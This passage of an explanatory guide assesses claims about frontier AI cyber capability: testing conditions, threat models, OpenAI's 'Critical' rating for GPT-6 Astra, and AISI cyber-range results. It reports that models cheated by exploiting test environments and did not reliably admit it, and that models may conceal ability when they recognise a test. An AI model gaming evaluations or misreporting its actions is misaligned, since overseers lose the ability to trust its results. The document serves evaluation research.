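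The sample includes only users whom Anthropic caught, banned and could describe in enough detail. It excludes anyone who escaped notice, used a competitor's model or ran a downloaded one, so the 6.5% figure can't be applied to attackers in general. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. On the scale above, these findings are "shown by the developer".

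### Why a test can give too low a result

In a test, unlike in a real attack, the testers know the goal and can count the failures. But the score also depends on how they ran the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have. An experienced attacker may therefore build a much stronger system from the same model than the testers did.

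A model's success rate also depends on its budget, which testers usually measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In cyber tests published in March 2026, AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling added five points, for example, a model that succeeds in 30% of attempts with 10 million tokens would succeed in 45% with 80 million. AISI had too few runs to give precise success rates, so an exact percentage from a small test deserves caution.

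AISI later found that a fixed token budget can also distort comparisons over time, because newer models make better use of a large budget and so are underestimated more. The Decoder reports that with 50 million tokens, the time horizons in AISI's tests doubled every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of the tasks.

A well-stated result therefore includes its conditions. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to AISI's own test setup, a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks similar to those in its narrow collection. AISI warns that results at this budget understate what the best models can do, and a state-funded attacker has no reason to stay within it.

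A model may also score below its actual ability. If its safeguards are on, it may refuse a task, and an automatic score can't always tell a refusal from a failure. A harder problem is that a model may conceal what it can do because it recognises that it is being tested. Testers should suspect this if a model handles difficult programming well but fails at simple hacking tasks that need the same skills.

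### Why a test can give too high a result

A model may succeed at an exercise because the target is easy, such as an unmonitored network with old flaws. If the published solution was in its training data, the model may be remembering the answer instead of working it out. Many exercises also tell the model exactly what to look for, while a real intruder has to find out what is worth taking.

Models also sometimes cheat, which AISI defines as taking actions outside the scope of the task, such as exploiting the test environment instead of the intended target. Every model AISI has checked for cheating tried it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. According to The Decoder, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, without any prompting to cheat. AISI doesn't treat cheating as proof of an intent to deceive. Breaking out of a test environment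 may take considerable skill, but it isn't the skill being scored, and only someone who reads the logs will notice that the model cheated.

Finally, a developer can choose which runs to show. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). A video of one successful run would prove that the model can complete the task, but not that an attacker could rely on it.

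### What a threat model has to state

Even an accurate score means little until somebody says which attack it is supposed to represent. That description is called a threat model. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains what developers should put in one:

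- who the attacker is, how skilled they are and what they intend
- which tools, skills and resources the attack requires
- which vulnerabilities are in scope
- which techniques the attacker uses, and at which stages
- how much damage the attack would do

The developer should then identify the bottlenecks that currently stop this attacker and test whether the model removes them. Suppose a model can exploit known flaws in outdated websites in eight out of ten attempts. This could greatly help an amateur who wants to rob small businesses but lacks that skill. A group like APT1 already has it. If that group's bottleneck is having enough people to work inside 17 new networks at once, the score is almost no evidence of how much the model would help.

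The Forum acknowledges that developers' frameworks mostly deal with low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for how APTs might use a model. It suggests that APTs may gain less at first but could do the most harm. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expects attackers between these two skill levels to benefit most. Its *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* points out that AI-generated code still needs human expertise to be effective, and that less skilled users often can't recognise its mistakes. If CSIS is right, tests that concentrate on beginners miss the attackers who gain most, and they can't support a claim about APTs.

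The threat model also determines which tests are suitable. If the concern is a model that assists people, the best evidence is a controlled trial that compares a group working with the model to a similar group working without it. Such a trial can't show whether the model could run an intrusion alone, and testing for that requires at least a cyber range. A multiple-choice test of security knowledge is weak evidence of either ability. The Forum advises developers to combine several tests because a single one is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it also says nobody yet knows which combination would be enough.

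### Who gains from the claim

A developer can profit from a dramatic claim. A model that seems dangerous also seems powerful, which may attract investors, customers and government contracts. Anthropic, for example, has confidentially submitted a draft of the registration statement that US companies file before selling shares to the public. Strict rules prompted by an alarming report may also burden a large company less than its smaller competitors.

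The same company can profit from playing down the risk. A lower risk rating can mean fewer safeguards, an earlier release and less attention from regulators. Admitting that criminals used its model to break into a hospital could bring lawsuits and frighten customers away, so a developer has a reason to keep quiet or to describe the model's role as minor.

Other parties have interests too. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe. A victim may prefer to blame a highly capable AI system rather than its own failure to patch a server. An outside tester may want to stay on good terms with the developer that grants it access.

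None of this shows that a particular claim is false, but it suggests where to look first. If the speaker would gain from alarm, the likely faults are easy targets, selected runs and unreported human help. If the claim is reassuring, the likely faults are weak elicitation, a small budget and safeguards that were still on during testing. Some developers make both kinds of claim about the same model, praising its skill to customers and stressing its limits to regulators. In that case, it is worth checking whether both claims come from the same tests.

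## Checking a developer's declared capability level

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it declared that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules. It did not call the model an APT. A declared level is easier to check than a general claim of danger because the developer defined the level in advance. Readers can compare that definition with the six criteria for an APT, then compare the evidence with the definition.

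### What "Critical" means

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, defines a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. A model meets the exploit condition if it can find zero-days of every severity and write working exploits for them "without human intervention" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It meets the attack condition if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. A system is hardened if its makers or owners have removed known weaknesses and turned on extra protections, whether or not anybody is watching it.

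A model reaches the level below, High, by automating either complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. At both levels, a model can qualify through work on software flaws alone, without entering a company's network.

This definition dates from April 2025 and may not last, so it helps to check which version a later rating uses. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the old thresholds. The rewrite did not change the test for Astra, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, repeats both conditions almost word for word. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI was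 still using the label on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model, as Critical.

The table compares the two conditions with the six criteria.

| Criterion | Exploit condition | Attack condition | Where else OpenAI mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Required | Required | High level |
| Complete chain | Not required | Required | One of the two routes to High |
| Duration | Not required | Not required | An example of the top tier in a separate document |
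| Adaptation to defenders | Not required | Not required | An example of the top tier in a separate document |
| Autonomy | Required for finding flaws and writing exploits | Required once the model has its goal | "Long-range Autonomy", a research category |
| Own means | Not required | Not required | "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", a research category |

OpenAI studies some areas as research categories, which do not yet have High and Critical thresholds. Two of these categories cover abilities that would make a model an independent threat actor. Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, deceiving people where necessary. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation is the ability to survive, self-copy, resist shutdown and acquire resources. A model can reach Critical without these abilities.

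OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the separate document in the table, on 28 May to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own practice. The new framework's top cyber tier has the same definition as Critical, but its examples include "sustained end-to-end operations without human intervention" and adaptation to hardened defences. The examples for the tier below include long, stealthy campaigns. These examples are the closest OpenAI comes to describing an APT's work, but a model can meet a tier's definition without matching all of them.

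Other developers' published rules were less specific in 2025. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model reached the cyber threshold if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's May 2025 scaling policy had no formal cyber threshold, but it listed cyber operations as an area to investigate and gave hard-to-detect network intrusions as one example. Neither developer required a model to maintain access for months or contend with active defenders to reach any level.

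### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It cited internal tests from the previous few days and expert views, but published no scores. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that further tests had led the company to believe that Astra met the Critical threshold.

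These statements need different evidence. A developer can no longer rule out a level once its tests are too easy to reveal a model's limits. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold for this reason, "even in the absence of direct evidence". It adds that some tests can help rule out a level, but that a good score on them doesn't establish that the model has reached it. The August statement was therefore a precaution, and the evidence that the model had reached Critical capability came a month later.

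The September announcement is a positive claim. OpenAI doesn't state which condition Astra met, but it says the rating reflects an ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That describes the exploit condition, though in slightly weaker terms than the framework's "without human intervention", since a person might help occasionally without guiding every step.

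OpenAI had reasons both to rate Astra Critical and to avoid doing so. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, and it did delay parts of Astra's development and release. But the rating also lets OpenAI advertise the model's skill to security teams. Because these incentives conflict, the rating has to be judged on the evidence.

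### What the exploit benchmarks measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. OpenAI used several for Astra, and most of them concern V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. OpenAI's system card shows many of the scores only in charts, so the scores in the table come from the list in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, except the Sandbox Bench score, which is in the card's text. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous leading model.

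| Benchmark | The model's task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known V8 flaws into working exploits | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Do the same with 20 recently disclosed V8 flaws | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into exploits that run the model's own code on the target | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in two JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
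| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code, in one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 software components, such as file readers and network filters | 45.5% | 4.5% |

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a perfect score on ExploitBench among the model's headline results. That score is the easiest to misread, because the model starts with the faulty source code, a short description of the flaw, the fix that the programmers later made, and debugging tools. The target is also V8 alone, not a complete browser with all its protections.

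The scoring is generous too. Each flaw has 16 signs of progress, and the model has five attempts. If the model runs code of its choice in any attempt, it gets full credit for that flaw. A model that succeeded in only 40% of attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success in five (1 − 0.6⁵). The score of 100% therefore means that Astra exploited every flaw at least once, though it may have failed many attempts.

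OpenAI warns that exposure to old flaws during training may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given. It then recalled a different V8 flaw from the following year, built an attack on that one and received credit. This took skill, but it doesn't show what Astra could do with a flaw it had never read about.

The second version of ExploitBench deals with this problem by using 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39% on it, compared with 100% on the older version, though memory may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of code execution, while the older score also includes partial credit and counts the best of five attempts. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable because both models faced the same recent flaws, and Astra scored more than three times as high.

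During this test Astra also found two zero-days in V8 and used them in its exploits. This is better evidence of skill than the percentage, because there was no published solution for the model to have learned. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI was still reporting both flaws to V8's maintainers and had not released the details. Outsiders will be able to check the claim if the maintainers credit the finder when they publish their fixes.

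ExploitGym has stricter rules. The model gets an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an attack that retrieves a secret text from a remote target. A judging program checks that the model used the intended flaw, and partial progress earns nothing. Astra succeeded in fewer than half of the tasks. OpenAI capped the number of tokens but not the time, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

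On Sandbox Bench, Astra broke 10 of the 22 components and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI modelled the targets on software it uses to contain its own models. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, and OpenAI withheld the names of the affected products while their makers worked on fixes.

### The browser and the operating system

The tests closest to the exploit condition had no planted flaws and no descriptions to start from. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and the kernel of an operating system, the core program that controls the machine. Astra had to find unknown flaws in each and combine them into a working attack. It had the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, copies that could work on parts of the task. The experts could step in for safety and to check results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

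Astra broke the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, opening a web file in the browser was enough for the attack to escape the sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and run commands on the machine.

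Astra needed up to 12 hours to build an attack on the operating system that turned an ordinary user's access into full control. An attacker can use this only after getting onto the machine some other way. Combined with the browser attack, it might let an intruder use a malicious web page to take control of a computer, but OpenAI doesn't report that Astra combined them or that the two targets ran on the same machine.

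These results are good evidence that Astra can attack hardened software with very little human help. The second browser run is a small exception, because people gave the model a new instruction after noticing that it had finished with an easier target than intended. Under the strict definition of autonomy in the six criteria, that instruction counts as affecting the outcome.

OpenAI withheld the product names, the exact configurations and the workings of the exploits. This is reasonable while users remain at risk, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how hard the targets were. OpenAI also mentions "several" long tests on real targets but describes only these two, and it doesn't give the number of runs or failures. The framework requires exploits in "many" critical systems without specifying a number, so OpenAI judges for itself whether a browser, a kernel and the smaller components are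 enough. The evidence for the full designation remains "shown by the developer".

The results also come from a version of Astra that most customers can't use, so the Critical rating doesn't measure what an ordinary criminal could get from the model. With its normal safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit in one of OpenAI's tests. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved defenders.

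Later evidence on a related model is somewhat easier to check. According to CNA, OpenAI said its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, classified as highly severe. Mozilla has begun to release fixes, which supports the claim that the model helps find real flaws but doesn't show how much of the work the researchers did.

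### What Irregular confirmed

Irregular, an outside security company that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular says it did the work with OpenAI and thanks the company for its commitment to testing, but doesn't state who paid. OpenAI summarises the results in its system card. Irregular used its own tasks and published an unfavourable finding alongside the favourable ones, so its results qualify as "shown by an outside tester". But Irregular depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and no second laboratory has repeated these tests.

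Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal that the testers can verify, with no planted flaw and no prescribed route. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels, which are predictions, seem to be imperfect indicators of how hard a challenge is for a model. The overall improvement is large enough that this matters little.

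Astra found several zero-days in these tests. One let it run commands on a widely used database server. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox around web content, so a real attacker would have needed a further exploit to escape it. A third, in an up-to-date mobile phone, let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. These flaws differ greatly in value to an intruder, which is one reason a count of zero-days is a poor measure of danger.

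Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own browser and kernel tests, and with a definition of Critical that depends on hardened systems. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, or Astra may have had more time or more subagents in OpenAI's tests. Outsiders can't tell without the product names and configurations. Irregular's results therefore confirm that Astra finds and exploits unknown flaws in real products, much more often than its predecessor, but they don't confirm the part of the definition that separates Critical from High.

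Two smaller sets of tests come closer to an intruder's work. One of them, CyScenarioBench, has ten multi-stage operations in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. Astra completed nine of them at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some evidence that Astra can carry out a complete attack chain, though tests in simulated networks, such as AISI's, measure that more directly.

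The other set contains 22 short tasks. Astra succeeded every time in the tasks that involved simulated network attacks or finding and exploiting flaws. In the evasion tasks it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single score for "cyber capability" would hide that Astra had improved greatly at breaking software but barely at avoiding detection, which matters more for staying in a network.

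### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had made a similar claim in April 2026, when it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It first gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before others had such a tool. Because most of the flaws were still unpatched, Anthropic described just a few in detail. Outsiders could examine those examples but could not verify the total.

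The security company AISLE objected that the skill was less exceptional than it sounded. It gave the code around some of the published flaws to much smaller and cheaper models, and found that several of them could recognise the problem. AISLE concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. It sells such a system, so it has an interest in this conclusion, much as Anthropic has an interest in the opposite one.

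The objection to AISLE's experiment is that recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is far easier than finding it in a large program, and someone had already done the search by selecting the right piece. A fair comparison would give both models the whole program and the same budget, and would count false alarms, because a model that calls all code dangerous will also flag the real flaws. The experiment does weaken the claim that only the most advanced models can understand these flaws, but it doesn't show how well the smaller models would find them unaided or turn them into exploits.

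Both sides were arguing about Mythos Preview's skill. Even if Anthropic was right about every flaw, its count of them has no bearing on whether the model could stay in a network or respond to people trying to remove it.

### Why an exploit is not an operation

An exploit solves one problem in an intrusion. The zero-days in these results therefore don't show that the model can do what the best state APT groups do, even though those groups use zero-days too. APT1 usually got in with a deceptive email, and most of its work came afterwards. A zero-day doesn't guarantee entry either. Hutchins and colleagues described an attempt in which the intruder's email carried a zero-day and the defenders still stopped the attack.

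Mistakes also matter less in a laboratory than they might on a live network. An exploit that fails often crashes the program it attacks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could crash its own copy of the browser repeatedly for 29 hours and start again each time. In a company's network, a few crashes might be enough to alert the security operations team. A careful attacker would develop the exploit on private machines first and use it only when it worked. A model with Astra's skills is therefore very useful to an existing APT group, which can already do the rest of the operation. The tests are much weaker evidence that the model could run the whole operation alone.

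OpenAI seems to recognise the difference when it describes the threats it wants to prevent. It considers whether Astra would reduce the time, cost or expertise needed to find flaws, link the steps of an attack and "sustain an intrusion". The system card reports tests of finding flaws, as well as Irregular's tests of linking steps. Its section on cyber capabilities reports no test of sustaining an intrusion while defenders try to end it.

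A model can be dangerous without resembling an APT. One of OpenAI's scenarios is an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system. Such a worm could do enormous damage within hours, even if its maker never returned to any infected machine.

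## Reading tests of complete intrusions in simulated networks

Exploit tests leave out most of an intrusion. A cyber range covers much of the rest, because the model has to cross a whole simulated network, use what it learns on one machine against the next and recover when something fails. AISI has tested several generations of models on its own ranges. On 1 December 2026, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, had beaten its hardest range in all 12 attempts. How far this result supports a claim about APTs depends on what was in the network, where the model started and what it had to achieve.

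### How a range test works

Testers build the network from virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share hardware. They choose its protections and where to put the valuable data. They often also plant a route to the goal, a series of weaknesses that the model can exploit one after another. This guarantees that the exercise has a solution, whereas a real intruder can spend days on a machine that brings them no closer to their goal.

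Testers also choose where the attack starts. In July 2026, AISI described its ranges as starting at initial network access, so they largely skip the work of choosing a victim and reaching its network. AISI also said the ranges had no active defenders, defensive software or penalties for setting off alarms.

The model then gets a goal and a token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a budget of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company. The testers repeat the attack several times because a model's choices are partly random and two runs can go very differently.

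Testers can score a run by how many steps it completes or only by whether it reaches the goal. Counting steps shows progress before any model can finish, but it can overstate what an attacker achieved, since one who stops after 16 of 32 steps may have stolen nothing. Counting only finished runs avoids this problem, though it gives the same zero to a model that fails at the last step and a model that never leaves the first machine.

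### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack's 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, include exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours, roughly a tenth of the time for the 192-hour task that IAPS used in its forecast for HACCAs. The target is also easy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) later described it as a "small, weakly defended company network".

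Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed about 16 of the 32 steps on average. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. No publicly released model had done this before. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish it. AISI thought such abilities were increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can produce a model that is good at intrusions without training it for them.

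AISI published figures for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April and again in May, and the counts differ. The May count for Mythos Preview comes from a later checkpoint (a different saved version of the model). Tech Jack Solutions gives about 6 of 10 for that checkpoint and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but warns that it could not confirm the numbers in AISI's own text. Anyone who quotes a score should therefore give its date and the version of the model. A small difference between two counts for GPT-5.5 isn't evidence of progress, because a model whose ability hasn't changed can easily succeed twice in one set of ten runs and three times in the next.

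AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial system. The completed attacks that AISI reported in April were on The Last Ones. They don't show that either model could finish Cooling Tower, because attacking industrial equipment requires knowledge that attacking an office network doesn't. A developer that says its model "solved AISI's cyber range" should specify which range.

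### What ten runs can prove

If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, its true success rate could be well below 30% or above 50%. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would get three or more successes in only about 2.5% of ten-run tests, and a model with a true rate of 65% would get three or fewer about as rarely.

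The interval for 6 of 10 is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps widely with the interval for 3 of 10. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes in 20 runs at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint may well be better, but these runs are weak evidence for it. Testers would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

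The length of the chain makes reliability harder to achieve. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and independent of each other. If a model passes each step with probability p, it finishes a run with probability p³². A success rate of 30% then requires

p = 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

or about 96% per step. A success rate of 60% requires about 98.4%. On these assumptions, an improvement of only two percentage points per step doubles the number of finished runs. This helps to explain how models can go from never finishing a range to finishing it often within a few months. It works in the other direction as well. If a chain were three times as long, the model with 96% per step would finish it in only 2.7% of runs (0.30³).

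The calculation is crude because real steps differ in difficulty. If 30 of the steps were trivial and the model had a 55% chance of succeeding at each of the other two, it would also finish about 30% of its runs. A defender could then stop most of the attacks by strengthening one of the two difficult points, while extra protection at the other 30 would achieve little.

The steps aren't independent either. A password the model finds early may help it several times later, and a wrong idea about the network may spoil the later steps. The model can also retry a failed step, so the 96% is its chance of eventually getting past a step within its budget. Its first attempts may fail much more than 4% of the time.

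Opus 4.6's results suggest that the later steps were harder. If all steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completes 16 of 32 on average would pass each step about 95% of the time and finish about one run in five. Yet no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before Mythos Preview. The lack of finished runs could be bad luck, since a model with that success rate would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. Many runs could also have got stuck at the same obstacle, which an average would not show.

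### How fast AISI's results have improved

AISI measures progress with a separate set of shorter tasks, using time horizons like METR's. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months for the horizon at 80% reliability. Over a year, task length would grow almost sixfold at the newer rate, compared with almost threefold at the older one. The 4.7-month estimate is for AISI's cyber tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, while AISI's 4.2-month figure is for METR's software tasks.

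Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the February trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Both models also had success rates near 100%, so the collection was becoming too easy to measure them properly. A horizon calculated from nearly perfect scores depends heavily on the few hardest tasks, so exact doubling times from that point on deserve little trust.

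Ranges are harder to saturate, but they can't easily be used to measure a rate of progress. The Last Ones and Zero Energy, AISI's range of December 2026, differ in their defences, goals and starting conditions. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder but can't put a number on the difference, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute also said it saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing down. This fairly describes its results up to December, but it doesn't tell us how long the acceleration will last.

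### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security, helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range, based on AISI's technical report. The range's Windows machines belong to three separate administrative domains, for corporate, management and research systems, so control of one doesn't automatically give control of the others. Staff sign in through a single service, administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection on the machines looks for malicious activity.

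Most importantly, AISI did not plant a route for the model to find. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, based on a second-hand summary, that the NCSC's review found no complete path to the goal. So nobody could be certain beforehand that the exercise had a solution, and the model could not simply look for a weakness that a tester would be likely to leave.

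Each model started on a machine with common penetration-testing tools and a connection to the network, but no login details for the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the research domain and prove this by recovering the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this objective.

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
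|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

The lower limit for 12 of 12 is 74% because a model with that true success rate would still succeed 12 times in a row about 2.5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of a fault in the testing equipment. AISI was right to leave it out if the fault had nothing to do with the model. Even if the run counted as a failure, its lower limit would only fall to about 62%.

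These intervals apply to repeated attacks on this one network. Twelve runs against the same machines, with the same settings and the same undiscovered weaknesses, can't show how often the model would succeed against twelve different companies. A single setup mistake that made the attack possible would have been present in every run.

GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure is weaker evidence of inability than the table suggests. If it also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. On Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, it succeeded a little under half as often as GPT-6 Astra, so the gap there was large but not total. A single hard range with one final objective can make a moderate difference in ability look total.

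AISI was most impressed by how the models worked. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It is good evidence of skill, because the designers had not written a solution that the models could have read.

The low cost also matters. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost about $11 an hour at public prices. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Several headlines used these figures, although they describe the best of 12 runs. According to Diario TI, AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of typical length would take about 185 hours in sequence, which is longer than those four days, so the testers must have run several at once. An attacker with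 the same access could target several victims at once in the same way. But the price covers only the model's computing, not the servers, preparation and staff of a real operation.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. Some coverage contrasted the five-hour run with the five months AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares building a test with passing it, and it doesn't tell us how long human attackers would need. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes Zero Energy as a weakly defended network, but AISI used that description for The Last Ones.

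### How the test conditions affected the result

The most serious problem was a mistake in the range's router that let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. The models could then reach protected internal services, including the servers that manage user accounts, without first breaking into outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but AISI accepts that they effectively started from assumed compromise. The score therefore overstates the models' ability to break in from outside, by an amount that can't be determined from the score.

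Real networks contain such mistakes too, and experienced attackers look for them, so it's reasonable to credit the models with skill for noticing the opening and finding a way onward from it. But AISI wanted to know whether the models could get through the outer defences, and the test didn't show this because they never had to.

The mistake also raises a question about cheating, since AISI counts attacks on the test environment as cheating. On a range with a planted route, testers can compare a run with the expected steps. Zero Energy has no list of expected steps, so a reviewer has to read the logs and decide whether an unexpected move was clever or broke the rules. AISI treated the router problem as its own error, which seems fair because the router was part of the network AISI had told the models to attack.

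The score is also too high as a forecast for a well-defended company because the test had no security operations team. The endpoint protection was automatic, and no person or AI system responded to what happened. The models could experiment for hours on the machines they were attacking, and the test doesn't show whether a careful human team would have noticed.

AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could do much less than the score indicates. OpenAI tightened the safeguards before it released GPT-6.2 Astra and reserved the more permissive version for approved security specialists. A state that stole the model, or an attacker who got around the refusals, would face fewer of these limits.

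The table shows the other conditions that could have affected the score.

| Condition | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines | Too high | Credential Guard protects stored login secrets, which intruders use to move between machines |
| The software had no patches from September 2026 or later | Too high for an up-to-date network | The models may have used flaws that newer patches fix, although many companies are just as late |
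| The network was small and had no cloud services | Unclear | There were fewer ways in, but also less to search |
| There were no real users and no neglected old systems | Too low | The models had nobody to deceive and no forgotten machines to exploit |
| The goal was one administrator's password in scrambled form | Too high for a complete operation | The models didn't have to find valuable files or take them out of the network |
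| The internet was off | Too low | The models could not look up research or download tools |
| AISI used one setup without human guidance | Too low | A better agent framework, a larger budget or an expert's advice could help |

We can't add these effects together, because nobody has measured most of them. Credential Guard, for example, matters only if the models' route went through machines it would have protected. AISI could measure each effect by repeating the test with one condition changed at a time.

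*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the models' ability under these conditions. They succeeded in every completed run, so the range was too easy to find their limit, and better elicitation could only reveal more ability. But the score is not a minimum for real companies. A network with a correctly configured router, all its protections and an alert security team could bring the success rate well below 74%.

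AISI, an outside body, also concludes that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models, given a high-level goal, devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target. However, the rating's definition also requires the attack to be end to end, and a run that begins inside the network is only partial evidence of that.

### The NCSC's reading, and open-weight models

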